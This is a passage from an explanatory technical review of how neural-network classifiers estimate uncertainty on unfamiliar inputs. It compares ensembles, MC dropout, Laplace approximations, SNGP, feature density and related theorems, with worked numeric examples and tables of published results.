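The same network can be less confident on some unfamiliar inputs and more confident on others. In a two-class ReLU network without biases, multiplying the input by a positive factor multiplies the logit lead, the gap between the two logits, by the same factor. Suppose a familiar image has a lead of 6 and a confidence of 0.998. A noise image of similar brightness contains few of the learned features, so its lead is only 0.6 and its confidence is 0.646. Multiplying the noise by 20 raises the lead to 12 and the confidence to 0.999994. If the pixel range allows only a doubling,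 the lead rises to 1.2 and the confidence to 0.769.

Hein and colleagues observed both effects in real networks. Their networks remained very confident on scaled-up noise even within the valid pixel range. This is evidence against Pearce and colleagues' argument that magnified inputs pose no obvious problem for images, text or sound because their values have a limited range.

Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) explain the contradiction differently in *Exactness at Inference*. They trained small networks to compute x² from inputs between −3 and 3. Far outside that range, one network's output grew roughly linearly, reaching about 1,100 at x = 200, where the correct answer is 40,000. They expect such divergence only in networks that predict unbounded numbers and have no normalisation layers, and point out that softmax outputs cannot diverge. But a classifier's logits can diverge while its probabilities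 tend to 0 and 1, so the limit on softmax outputs doesn't explain why classifiers become less confident. Normalisation can't be the whole explanation either, because Kang and colleagues found that features also weakened in networks without it.

The number of input variables probably matters too. Pearce and colleagues point out that with only a few variables, a network has little to filter, and the most obvious way to make an unusual input is to magnify a familiar one. This may be why total uncertainty fell most clearly on tabular data about students but usually rose on images and text. But the experiments differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only weak evidence.

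Pearce and colleagues also predict that the average entropy of an ensemble's members should rise on unfamiliar data, even if some members become more certain. Christensen and colleagues' results on held-out image classes fit this prediction, but in Thuy and Benoit's results on the Greek hero course, the members' average entropy fell.

### A rise that looks like label noise

The whole rise appears in the aleatoric term, so the output doesn't show whether an input is ambiguous or unfamiliar. A digit that could be a 1 or a 7 and a picture of a shirt may both get an entropy of 1 bit. Pearce and colleagues accept this limitation but focus on tasks with little ambiguity, where high entropy is a better sign of unfamiliarity. They found an AUROC of about 94% for a network trained on MNIST and tested on clothing, compared with 84% in an experiment by Mukhoti and colleagues that added ambiguous digits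 to the training data.

Ambiguous familiar inputs also raise the threshold. Suppose one familiar input in ten is ambiguous and has an entropy of 0.9 bits, while the rest have entropies close to zero. A threshold that accepts 95% of familiar inputs can't be lower than 0.9 bits. An unfamiliar input whose entropy has risen to 0.7 bits then passes as familiar, even though the network is more uncertain about it than about 90% of the familiar inputs.

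*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) measured this problem on ImageNet, where many photographs show objects from more than one class, so networks are rightly uncertain about which label to give them. Softmax-based scores distinguished these photographs from images of unknown classes with an AUROC of only about 60%. Across 14 models and several sets of unfamiliar images, the average false-acceptance rate was over 60%. On pictures of striped textures, the scores did no better than guessing.

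They also report false-acceptance rates above 92% for a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Not all of these acceptances are failures, because one of the two test datasets, SNLI, uses the same task and labels as the training data, and a model that still answers correctly on it should be confident.

Networks are especially likely to make confident predictions on unknown classes that resemble known ones. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls this the "familiarity trap". Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The task didn't require features that separate cats from dogs, and the network's features for the two animals overlapped heavily. Even a score based on the distance between features, which doesn't use softmax, had an AUROC of just 53.7%.

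## How can the missing model uncertainty be supplied?

A single network makes one prediction per input, so there is no disagreement between predictions for its epistemic term to measure. Several networks, or one network with a probability distribution over its weights, give several predictions to compare. Other methods keep the single prediction and separately measure how far an input lies from the training data.

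### Deep ensembles and MC dropout

The simplest way to get more predictions is to train the network more than once. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, turned this into a standard method:

1. Create M networks of the same design, each with its own random starting weights. They recommend five.
2. Train each network on the whole training set, in its own random order, with the usual loss.
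3. Run a new input through all the networks and average their probabilities.

The networks never interact, so they can train in parallel. Training each member on a random resample of the data, as older ensemble methods did, made the results worse. A sample of N examples drawn with replacement from N contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and neural networks usually benefit from more data. Different starting weights and data orderings made the members different enough without resampling. An optional step also trains each network on copies of the examples altered slightly to raise its loss, which helped on some datasets.

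MC dropout needs only one trained network. During training, dropout sets each unit's output to zero with a fixed probability, making a new random selection at every step. People normally turn dropout off after training, but MC dropout leaves it on and passes the same input through the network repeatedly. Each pass uses a different subset of the units, so the formulas for TU, AU and EU apply to the passes as they do to separate networks.

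MC dropout has a Bayesian interpretation, in which the forward passes are samples from an approximate posterior. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues doubt this interpretation when the dropout rate is fixed in advance, because any sensible approximation to a posterior has to depend on the training data. They find it more plausible to see the passes as an ensemble whose members share weights.

"Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles" compares ensembles with MC dropout on classes absent from training. Networks trained on MNIST digits had low entropy on new digits with either method. On images of letters, entropy rose much faster as networks were added to the ensemble than as passes were added to MC dropout, which still gave some letters an entropy near zero. The ensemble's members agreed most about the letter "I", which looks like a 1. Networks trained on house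 numbers and tested on CIFAR-10 showed the same pattern. Ensembles trained only on ImageNet's dogs also became more uncertain about its other pictures as networks were added.

The researchers then mixed digits with letters and accepted only predictions above a chosen confidence. With MC dropout, accuracy on the accepted predictions could be low even at a high threshold, while the ensembles were much more reliable. Entropy may still not rise enough on letters, since most methods in the 2019 benchmark by Ovadia and colleagues had very low entropy on them.

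An ensemble also makes fewer mistakes on familiar images. On ImageNet, the error rate was 22.2% for one network, 19.1% for five and 18.7% for ten. Ensembles of five or ten networks need five or ten times as much training, memory and computation as one network.

### Why the members agree near the data and part away from it

Every ensemble member is trained to fit the same labels, so the members make similar predictions at the training inputs. Away from those inputs, their predictions can differ because each network started from a different random initialization and learned a different function.

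Take the earlier model with training inputs between −1 and 1 and a logit difference of 2x. A second network might have learned the difference

2x − 4 max(0, x − 1)

The two networks make identical predictions on the training range, so no training example could distinguish them. At x = 3, the first has a logit difference of 6 and gives the first class a probability of 0.998, while the second has a difference of −2 and gives it 0.119. The average probability is 0.558, which gives a total uncertainty of 0.990 bits, of which 0.276 are aleatoric and 0.714 epistemic. Between x = 1 and x = 3, the first network's uncertainty falls from 0.527 to 0.025 bits, while the pair's total uncertainty rises from 0.527 to 0.990 bits.

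Mukhoti and colleagues trained five networks on a single input variable. The networks' epistemic uncertainty was high only in the gap in the training data, where they disagreed, while their total uncertainty was also high where the labels were ambiguous. However, the training procedure does not force the networks to disagree, and networks with the same design and data can extrapolate in the same way.

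A fitted model depends on its sample of training data as well as on its random start. A deep ensemble leaves out the effect of the data sample because its members share one training set. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (Jain and Bates, 2025) measures both effects by putting random weights on the training examples, to imitate new samples of data, and training an ensemble on each reweighted set. This splits the epistemic term into a part due to the data and a part due to randomness in training. In the paper's experiments, the part due to training randomness, which a deep ensemble captures, was larger.

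The full estimate provably approaches the Bayesian epistemic term as the amount of data grows, assuming that some setting of the weights gives the true label probabilities. This assumption is much harder to defend under distribution shift, because the training data can't confirm it for unfamiliar inputs.

### A Gaussian distribution over the weights

Another approach, which takes less compute, keeps one trained network and puts a Gaussian distribution around its weights. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) proves that this keeps a two-class ReLU network's confidence below a limit smaller than 1, however far an input lies from the training data.

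Let a be the first class's logit minus the second's. Because the weights are uncertain, a is uncertain too, and we take it to be Gaussian with mean m and variance v. Averaging sigmoid(a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a)) over this distribution gives the averaged probability of the first class. This average has no exact formula, but we can closely approximate it in three steps.

We first replace sigmoid(a) with Φ(λa), where Φ(u) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below u. The two curves have almost the same shape, and λ = √(π/8) gives them the same slope at zero.

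Next, average Φ(λa) over a. Let ε be a standard Gaussian variable independent of a. Then Φ(λa) is the probability that ε is below λa, so its average is the probability that ε − λa is negative. This difference is Gaussian with mean −λm and variance 1 + λ²v, which makes the probability

Φ(λm / √(1 + λ²v))

Finally, turn Φ back into a sigmoid. For a positive m, this gives

confidence ≈ sigmoid(m / √(1 + (π/8)v))

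When the variance v is 0, the formula returns the single network's confidence. A larger v divides the logit gap by a larger number, much as a temperature does, except that the divisor depends on the input.

In the ReLU theorem, the features of an input eventually grow in proportion to its distance t along a ray. The mean m is linear in the features, so it grows like t. The variance is quadratic in them, so it grows like t² and its square root grows like t. The ratio of the mean to the square root of the variance therefore approaches a constant.

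Suppose the data leave the slope of the logit gap uncertain, with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. At distance t, the gap has mean m = 2t and variance v = t².

| t | Single network: confidence | Entropy (bits) | Gaussian weights: confidence | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.527 | 0.845 | 0.623 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.025 | 0.944 | 0.313 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.959 | 0.247 |
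| limit | 1 | 0 | 0.961 | 0.240 |

Total uncertainty still falls with distance, from 0.62 to 0.24 bits, but not to zero. At large distances, almost every possible slope gives a nearly certain prediction, so the aleatoric term disappears. The remaining uncertainty is all epistemic and comes from the 2.3% of slopes that are negative and predict the other class. The exact limit of the averaged confidence is therefore 0.977, with an entropy of 0.16 bits. The formula gives a slightly lower confidence because the sigmoid and Φ differ in their tails.

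The researchers also showed that a Gaussian over only the last layer's weights is enough. Let μ be the mean of those weights and s the smallest variance they have in any direction. If h is the feature vector, m is at most ‖μ‖‖h‖ and v is at least s‖h‖². The length of h cancels far from the data, which leaves

confidence ≤ sigmoid(‖μ‖ / √((π/8)s))

The bound is always below 1, but it can be too close to 1 to be useful. With ‖μ‖ = 2 and s = 0.01, it differs from 1 by about 10⁻¹⁴.

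### The Gaussian in practice

Kristiadi and colleagues obtained the Gaussian from a Laplace approximation, which needs no retraining. The Gaussian is centred on the trained weights, and its covariance comes from the curvature of the loss there. If the loss rises steeply when a weight changes, the data constrain that weight tightly and its variance is small. With two classes, the predicted class never changes, because dividing the logit gap by a positive number does not change its sign.

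The method still requires choosing the variance of the prior. A larger variance lowers confidence far from the data, but also on familiar inputs, so the researchers looked for a value that gave good predictions on familiar images and high entropy on random noise. They tested the method on pairs of classes that are hard to tell apart, and on noise images with pixel values multiplied by 100.

| Mean confidence | Own test images: single network | With Laplace | Scaled noise: single network | With Laplace |
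|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST pair | 99.9% | 79.4% | 100.0% | 67.5% |
| CIFAR-10 pair | 96.3% | 76.4% | 98.9% | 50.6% |
| SVHN pair | 99.4% | 80.7% | 98.8% | 51.2% |
| CIFAR-100 pair | 94.5% | 66.7% | 100.0% | 53.5% |

Confidence on scaled noise came close to the ideal 50% for three of the four pairs. It also fell by 19 to 28 percentage points on familiar images. In theory the predicted classes stay the same, so accuracy should barely have changed. The networks were therefore probably underconfident on these images.

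The theorem covers two-class classification, and the researchers expected the same effect with more classes. On noise multiplied by 2,000, the last-layer method lowered mean confidence from 98.7% to 17.4% for a ten-class CIFAR-10 network, but only from 100.0% to 99.9% for one trained on MNIST. A Gaussian over the weights of all the layers lowered the MNIST figure to 55.6%. There was less room for improvement on ordinary unfamiliar images. With the CIFAR-10 network, the AUROC for detecting images of house numbers rose from 95.8% to 96.4%.

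### Making the variance grow faster

Confidence would fall all the way to an even split if the variance grew faster than t². The same three researchers achieved this faster growth in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020). They attribute the quadratic growth to the finite number of ReLU units, because no new source of uncertainty appears once an input has passed the last point where a unit switches on or off.

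One remedy adds a random function built from infinitely many ReLU units, spaced evenly along each input variable and given random weights. At position t, a unit that switches on at c outputs t − c, so it adds variance in proportion to (t − c)². Integrating over c from 0 to t gives t³/3, so the total added variance grows with the cube of the distance from 0.

If v = t² + 0.1t³ in the example above, confidence rises from 0.842 at t = 1 to 0.927 at t = 3, then falls to 0.904 at t = 10 and 0.724 at t = 100. It tends to 0.5 because the ratio of m to √v shrinks like 1/√t for large t. The researchers proved that with C classes the confidence tends to 1/C, the least confident prediction possible. Total uncertainty therefore eventually rises toward its maximum, although in this example it falls first.

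The added function has a mean of zero and almost no variance near the training data, so it can be combined with a network that already has a Gaussian distribution over its weights. It has little effect at moderate distances from the data, so Kristiadi and colleagues also applied it to the network's internal features, where an unfamiliar image may lie farther from the training data than it does in pixel space. They measured false-acceptance rates, averaged over five sets of unfamiliar images.

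| Trained on | Single network | Ensemble | Last-layer Laplace | Laplace with the extension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28.2% | 23.0% | 24.8% | 3.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 38.9% | 51.0% | 29.8% | 29.6% |
| SVHN | 17.8% | 11.3% | 15.7% | 13.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 72.2% | 74.7% | 69.5% | 65.8% |

The extension helped greatly on MNIST and only slightly elsewhere. Also using noise images to tune it lowered the rate for CIFAR-10 to 24.2% but made calibration on familiar images slightly worse. The ensemble did worse than a single network on two of the four datasets, so using more models doesn't always make unfamiliar images easier to detect.

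### Measuring distance with a Gaussian process

The radial basis function networks described earlier become uncertain far from the data because their logits shrink with distance. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) puts a similar layer at the end of a deep network. The method, called the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP), changes the network in two places.

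It replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, a distribution over functions whose values at nearby inputs are strongly correlated. *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* (2025) writes out the result. The layer turns the network's internal features h(x) into a longer list

φ(x) = cos(W h(x) + b)

where W and b are random and stay fixed. Each logit is then Gaussian, with a mean that is linear in φ(x) and the variance

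v(x) = φ(x)ᵀ (ΨᵀΨ + I)⁻¹ φ(x)

Here the rows of Ψ are the lists φ for the training inputs, and I is the identity matrix. Suppose every list, treated as a vector, has length 1, and all n training inputs share the same list. An input with that list has a variance of 1/(1 + n), or 0.001 for n = 999. An input whose list is perpendicular to the shared list has a variance of 1. The variance is therefore small in directions that many training examples cover and large in directions that none cover.

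The output layer can only measure distance between features, so feature collapse would defeat it. SNGP's second change, spectral normalisation, is meant to prevent this. It limits how much a layer can stretch the difference between two inputs. In a residual network, each block adds a correction g(x) to its input x. If g stretches differences by a factor of at most c, the triangle inequality gives

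(1 − c)‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖(x + g(x)) − (x′ + g(x′))‖ ≤ (1 + c)‖x − x′‖

The right-hand side keeps the features from changing too abruptly. The left-hand side keeps different inputs apart, but only if c is below 1. In the experiments with the software library *probly* (2026), the limit for SNGP is 6.0, so the inequality does not guarantee that different inputs stay apart. Experiments are then needed to determine whether the features preserve distance.

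*probly* turns the uncertain logits into probabilities by drawing 100 samples from the Gaussian process and averaging the predictions. According to Gillis and Trappenberg, SNGP instead rescales the logits by default, using their variance in a formula like the one derived above for two classes. They rank SNGP among the strongest methods that use one model, but say it can't represent disagreement between networks that reached different solutions. *Deep Classifiers with Label Noise Modeling and Distance Awareness* (2021) makes the related point that SNGP captures distance from the data but not uncertainty about the network's parameters, which an ensemble does capture.

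The 2020 paper reports that SNGP was competitive with a deep ensemble on images and on classifying questions put to a chatbot, and ran about as fast as a single network. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), an extended version, also reports accuracy similar to an ordinary network's. Mukhoti and colleagues found a smaller benefit in their own comparison.

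### Feature density as a separate measure

Mukhoti and colleagues left the softmax layer in place and measured familiarity after training. Their method, Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU), uses a residual network with spectral normalisation. It collects the feature vectors of the training images and fits one Gaussian to each class, with its own mean and covariance. The density of a new feature vector z is

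q(z) = Σₖ q(z | k) q(k)

where q(k) is the share of class k in the training data. A low density marks the input as unfamiliar, and the system should then ignore the softmax output. If the density is high, the softmax entropy serves as the estimate of label noise.

The case for a second measure starts from the theorem described earlier, about ensemble members whose own entropy ranks two inputs in the wrong order. Ensembles detect unfamiliar inputs because their members extrapolate arbitrarily and so disagree. Someone who trains a single network gets only one of these extrapolations and can't know in advance whether its entropy will be high or low. Softmax entropy therefore can't reliably identify epistemic uncertainty.

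The argument shows that softmax entropy is unreliable, but not that it is useless. The argument applies when the ensemble's epistemic term works well, and Mukhoti and colleagues accept that this will not hold for every design. In their tests, a single network's entropy did fairly well. The table gives AUROCs for networks trained on CIFAR-10.

| Measure | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
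| Softmax entropy, one network | 94.4% | 89.4% | 88.4% |
| SNGP | 94.0% | 91.1% | 90.0% |
| Feature density (DDU) | 97.9% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Ensemble of five, total uncertainty | 97.7% | 92.1% | 90.1% |
| Ensemble of five, epistemic term | 97.2% | 91.3% | 90.9% |

These datasets contain few ambiguous pictures, which makes softmax entropy look better than it is. To show the problem, Mukhoti and colleagues built Dirty-MNIST, which mixes ordinary digits with an equal number of generated ones that could belong to more than one class. They used pictures of clothing as the unfamiliar inputs. Softmax entropy was high for the ambiguous digits, as it should be, but its values for the clothing were spread across the same range. This overlap explains the AUROC of about 84% mentioned earlier, which was similar for three different networks.

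Feature density scored 99.9% with the residual network that had spectral normalisation, but 89% and 71% with two older designs that had neither residual connections nor normalisation. In the older designs, some clothing images had features like those of digits, so density could not tell them apart. In a separate CIFAR-10 test, a residual network scored 97.9% on SVHN with spectral normalisation and 96.1% without it, so the residual connections may matter more than the normalisation.

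Feature density can also help find examples worth labelling. One experiment started with 20 labelled digits and repeatedly added labels for the five most uncertain images in a pool that had 60 ambiguous digits for every clear one. With feature density, the network reached 70% accuracy after 240 labels. With softmax entropy, it never got above about 50%, because that measure kept selecting ambiguous digits, whose labels did little to improve the network. An ensemble's epistemic term also worked well, but its total uncertainty did worse than feature density.

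Using the fitted Gaussians as the classifier as well would make the softmax layer unnecessary, but the parameters that best describe where features lie generally don't give the best class probabilities. In a small example with mislabelled points, the Gaussians showed no ambiguity at a point whose label was uncertain.

DDU does not change total uncertainty. Its density isn't measured in bits, so it can't be added to the softmax entropy, which may still be close to zero for an unfamiliar image. A system that refers difficult cases to a person therefore needs two thresholds, one for density and one for entropy.

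DUQ, another single-pass method, measures both kinds of uncertainty by the distance from an input's features to the nearest class centre. Mukhoti and colleagues point out that an ambiguous digit lies between two centres and is far from both, so DUQ can't distinguish it from an unfamiliar input. SNGP's samples could in theory separate the two kinds of uncertainty, but this would require the covariance between classes, which SNGP doesn't model.

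### An extra class for unfamiliar inputs

Adding a third class, trained on other pictures, allows a softmax classifier to label an input as neither cat nor dog. But if the new class's logit is linear in the features, like the other two, the cat or dog logit can still grow larger than it far from the training data.

Rashid and colleagues make the extra logit grow faster. With h² for the feature vector with every entry squared, their extra logit is

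z = w · h² + b

and every entry of w has to be positive. When the features grow in proportion to the distance t, the ordinary logits grow at most like t and the extra one like t². The researchers proved that no original class can then reach a confidence of 1 in the limit. For ReLU networks, under a condition like that of the original theorem, they proved that the extra class wins in almost every direction.

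Suppose the two original logits are t and −t, and the extra logit is 0.5t² − 5. At t = 1, the first class has a probability of 0.878 and the extra class 0.004. At t = 3, both probabilities have risen, to 0.968 and 0.029. At t = 6, the extra class has a probability of 0.999. The value of t at which the extra class overtakes the first depends on w and b, which the network learns from the additional pictures. How well the method handles unfamiliar images that resemble the known classes therefore depends on how well the additional pictures represent what the system will meet.

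The extra class also changes what a fall in total uncertainty means. At t = 6, the entropy over all three classes is about 0.01 bits. This low entropy is correct because the network assigns nearly all the probability to the extra class, which represents inputs that belong to neither original class. A system that accepts any input with low entropy would accept this one, so the system also has to check which class is most probable.

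### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong predictions

When a known class looks different from its training examples, like the dog in the raincoat, a good uncertainty measure should track the error rate and not just the distance from the training data.

In *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022) compared methods that use one pass and fixed weights, including SNGP, DUQ and DDU, with MC dropout, deep ensembles and ordinary softmax entropy as the shift grew stronger. They tested the methods on corrupted photographs and on labelling every pixel in street scenes, some from a driving simulator. The single-pass methods detected unknown inputs well, but many were poorly calibrated under shift, meaning that their uncertainty was a poor guide to how well the network was performing. For some methods, the strength of the regularisation meant to keep inputs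 apart was only weakly related to either detection or calibration.

A method that detects unfamiliar inputs well may not predict a classifier's errors well. It can detect unfamiliar inputs without using the classifier, for example by comparing pictures with the training set, but to predict the classifier's errors it has to take the classifier into account. Measuring an ensemble's disagreement does this to some extent, since it compares the members' predictions.

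### A prior that responds to the new input

Slavutsky and Blei (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, also criticise fixed measures of distance. They compare two training sets for a classifier with one input variable. One contains only inputs near the boundary between the classes, and the other only extreme inputs. Both differ from test data that cover the whole range. A classifier trained on the first set still does well because it has learned where the boundary is, while one trained on the second has seen no inputs near the boundary.

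They also see a limitation in ordinary Bayesian methods. The posterior p(w | D) depends on the training data and stays the same for every new input. Suppose one of two input variables hardly varies in training, so many values of its weight fit the data about equally well. If a new input has an unusual value of that variable, the choice of weight matters, and we can tell this without knowing the label.

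Their method, VIDS, therefore lets the prior depend on the new input x* as well as on the training inputs. With two classes, the new input multiplies the prior probability of each weight setting by

p(0 | x*, w) × p(1 | x*, w)

This product is largest, at 0.25, when the weights give both classes equal probability at x*. A logit gap of 4 reduces it to 0.018. The prior therefore gives less probability to weights that make confident predictions at x*. It also disfavors confident predictions on the training inputs, but the training labels counteract this effect, whereas the new input has no label to do so.

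Suppose two weight settings are equally probable before the new factor is applied, and their logit gaps at x* are 4 and 0. Averaging their predictions gives a confidence of 0.741. With the new factor, the first setting keeps 6.6% of the probability, and confidence falls to 0.532. If every setting that fits the training data gave a gap of 4, the factor would downweight them all equally and confidence would stay at 0.982. In this example, the method lowers confidence only when settings that fit the training data give different gaps at x*.

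Computing a new posterior for every input would be too slow, so Slavutsky and Blei train a second network that takes the new input's features and returns a Gaussian over the last layer's weights. To train it on examples of shift, they draw many small random samples from the training set, each of which differs somewhat from the whole. They report better accuracy and better-calibrated uncertainty than existing methods on synthetic and real data.

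The earlier layers stay fixed, however, so the method can't correct feature collapse.

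## When does uncertainty stay low even with many models?

With several models, the epistemic term can be positive, but it isn't guaranteed to be. Suppose the four models in the earlier example had all moved from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.99, 0.01) under shift. Because the models agree, the epistemic term stays at zero, and total uncertainty falls from 0.469 to 0.081 bits, just as it does for a single network.

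Total uncertainty can fall even when the models disagree. Suppose twenty models start from the same agreement on (0.9, 0.1). On the shifted input, nineteen predict (0.99, 0.01) and one predicts (0.01, 0.99), so the average is (0.941, 0.059). The epistemic term rises from 0 to 0.243 bits, but total uncertainty falls from 0.469 to 0.323 bits. In the earlier example where the total rose, one model in four disagreed.

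### Several ReLU networks far from the data

In *Know Your Limits*, Ulmer and Cinà (2020) extended the ReLU theorem of Hein and colleagues to ensembles and MC dropout. They took any finite number of ReLU networks and let one input variable grow without limit while the others stayed fixed, as if one of a patient's lab values became more and more extreme. They proved that four common measures of uncertainty then settle at fixed values: the largest class probability, the variance of the class probabilities across the networks, the total uncertainty and the epistemic term.

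As in the earlier proof, the moving input eventually stays in one linear region of every network. There, each logit is a constant plus a slope times the moving variable. Ulmer and Cinà assume that none of these slopes is zero, so every logit goes to plus or minus infinity. Moving the input further then barely changes the softmax probabilities. If this holds for every network, their average and the uncertainty measures also barely change.

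The theorem doesn't determine whether the fixed values are high or low. A two-class ensemble whose total uncertainty settled at 1 bit would detect distant inputs very well. Ulmer and Cinà's conclusion that these methods can't detect unfamiliar inputs reliably goes further than their theorem.

Ulmer and Cinà proved that a network's confidence tends to 1 under a second assumption, that no two classes have the same slope in the network's final region. When this holds for every network in an ensemble, the aleatoric term disappears, and total uncertainty depends only on how the networks split between the classes, as it did for completely certain models. The total tends to zero only if all the networks favour the same class at that distance, and the training data don't determine whether they do.

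Ulmer and Cinà illustrated the theorem with points in two interlocking crescents, one for each class. A single network, MC dropout and an ordinary ensemble all had large, open-ended regions of constant uncertainty. These regions were much less apparent in an anchored ensemble, whose training encourages its members to differ. They also checked the assumption about slopes for one network, and it failed at only about 6% of the plotted points.

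Kristiadi and colleagues' result for Gaussian weights is compatible with this, even though it keeps confidence below a limit smaller than 1. In both results uncertainty levels off with distance, but Kristiadi and colleagues average over the whole Gaussian, while Ulmer and Cinà's theorem covers a finite list of networks. A Gaussian with some variance in every direction covers infinitely many weight settings, and some of them always predict the other class. In the earlier example, where the slope had a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, these made up 2.3% of the total. A finite list may contain none that disagree. If we draw ten slopes at random from that Gaussian, all ten are positive 79% of the time, and the average confidence then tends to 1. With 100 draws, this still happens 10% of the time, so the limit isn't guaranteed to hold for a finite sample.

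Kristiadi and colleagues consider two classes and scale the whole input, while Ulmer and Cinà allow any number of classes and scale one variable.

### Six methods on data with known probabilities

Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025), in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, tested six methods on synthetic data with known class probabilities. Each input was a point in the plane, and the two classes differed only in how far their points tended to lie from the centre. Most training points lay within 30 units of the centre in one dataset and within 20 in the other. The unfamiliar test points were either 80 to 120 or 700 to 1,000 units away.

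Four of the methods used neural networks: an ordinary ensemble, an ensemble with a modified loss, an evidential network and MC dropout. The other two were a Gaussian process classifier and a Dirichlet process mixture, which estimates the density of points in each class. The researchers measured uncertainty by the standard deviation of the class probability, which reflects disagreement between possible models, not total uncertainty.

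All six methods were fairly well calibrated where training data were plentiful. On the distant points, the ReLU networks mostly gave probabilities close to 0 or 1 with a standard deviation close to 0. Exceptions included one ensemble whose members diverged. The Gaussian process gave a probability of about 0.5 with high uncertainty. The mixture's uncertainty was also high, but its probability moved away from 0.5 as the training set grew, perhaps because of numerical errors.

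Extreme probabilities weren't necessarily wrong on these datasets. The formulas that generated the data make the first class rare far from the centre, with a probability below one in ten million at 80 units. A network that confidently predicted the second class there would be right, although it had seen no data to support the prediction.

A further test avoids this problem by giving both classes the same distribution, so that the correct probability is 0.5 everywhere. Far from the centre, the probabilities from MC dropout and both kinds of ensemble varied greatly with the training settings and the direction. The evidential network gave 0.5 under some settings, which would put its total uncertainty at the maximum, but its standard deviation was still close to zero. Only the mixture gave both a probability of about 0.5 and a high standard deviation.

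Grefsrud and colleagues also tried many network sizes and training settings. The ReLU networks that gave less extreme probabilities far from the training data performed badly on familiar data. Replacing ReLU with tanh, a bounded function, sometimes raised uncertainty on distant points without reducing accuracy. The researchers warn against generalising from three simple datasets.

### Exact inference doesn't guarantee disagreement

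Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021) argue in *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?* that models can agree even under exact inference, so agreement in ensembles and MC dropout need not come from their approximation of the posterior. Suppose only two functions are possible, g and h, and they give different predictions for every input. Data generated by g soon rule out h. The posterior then puts all its probability on g, and the epistemic term is zero everywhere, including on inputs unlike any in the training data.

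In this example, the lack of uncertainty is justified because one of the two functions did generate the data. In general, the epistemic term depends on which functions the prior allows and how much those functions differ on inputs away from the data. A network's architecture and the prior over its weights together determine both.

Henning and colleagues studied infinitely wide networks, because under suitable priors these become Gaussian processes, and exact inference is possible when the task is to predict a number. The variance of the predicted function at a new input x* is

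σ²(x*) = k(x*, x*) − Σᵢ βᵢ(x*) k(x*, xᵢ)

The kernel k(x, x′) is the covariance between the function's values at inputs x and x′ before training. The first term is therefore the initial uncertainty at x*, and the sum is how much the training inputs xᵢ reduce it. The coefficients βᵢ depend on the training inputs and x*.

With the radial basis function kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2ℓ²), the initial uncertainty is 1 everywhere. The kernel decays with distance, so training reduces the uncertainty only near the training inputs, and it stays high elsewhere.

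With a ReLU network's kernel k, the initial uncertainty k(x, x) grows with the squared length of x, so an input near the origin starts with less uncertainty than one farther out, wherever the training data lie. The kernel's value for two inputs also doesn't track the distance between them. In an experiment with two clusters of training points, uncertainty followed the data less closely with the ReLU kernel than with the radial basis function kernel. Networks of moderate width gave results similar to the infinite-width case when the researchers sampled their weights by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), an accurate but computationally demanding way to approximate a posterior.

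These experiments show that a better approximation to the posterior doesn't necessarily make a network better at recognising unfamiliar inputs. But the networks predicted numbers from low-dimensional inputs, so we can't infer from them how often an image classifier's total uncertainty would stay low.

### Weights that the training data leave unconstrained

In the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits, the corner pixels are black, with a value of zero, in every training image. The network's first layer multiplies these zeros by weights, so changing those weights has no effect on the training loss. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) shows that Bayesian inference and ordinary training treat such weights very differently.

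Bayesian inference leaves the posterior for the weights on the corner pixels the same as the prior, so every sample from the posterior contains random values for them. Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights sets these weights to zero, so the corner pixels have no effect on any member of a deep ensemble.

Suppose a two-class model has the logit difference 2x₁ + wx₂, where w has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and x₂ is zero throughout training. Every member of an ensemble has w = 0, so for a new input with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, the ensemble's confidence is 0.881 and its total uncertainty is 0.527 bits, as if x₂ were still zero. Under the posterior, the logit difference for this input has a mean of 2 and a variance of 9. Averaging over the posterior with the approximation derived earlier for Gaussian weights gives a confidence of 0.719 and a total uncertainty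 of 0.857 bits.

Ignoring x₂ is right if x₂ is only noise in a corner pixel. But if a high x₂ indicates an unknown kind of object, every member still ignores it, and adding members doesn't help.

Izmailov and colleagues proved that the same thing happens whenever the training inputs are constant along some direction, even if no single pixel is constant. They were mainly concerned with accuracy. In the linear example, averaging over w doesn't change the predicted class, but in a network with hidden layers, the random weights disturb the internal features and can cause errors. In an earlier experiment, researchers sampled a CIFAR-10 network's weights by HMC and averaged the predictions. The average was over 5 percentage points more accurate than an ordinary network on normal test images, but on heavily pixelated ones it was only 44% accurate, compared with 69% for the ordinary network. On foggy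 and brightened MNIST digits, one version of the Bayesian neural network did no better than guessing, while a deep ensemble stayed above 90%.

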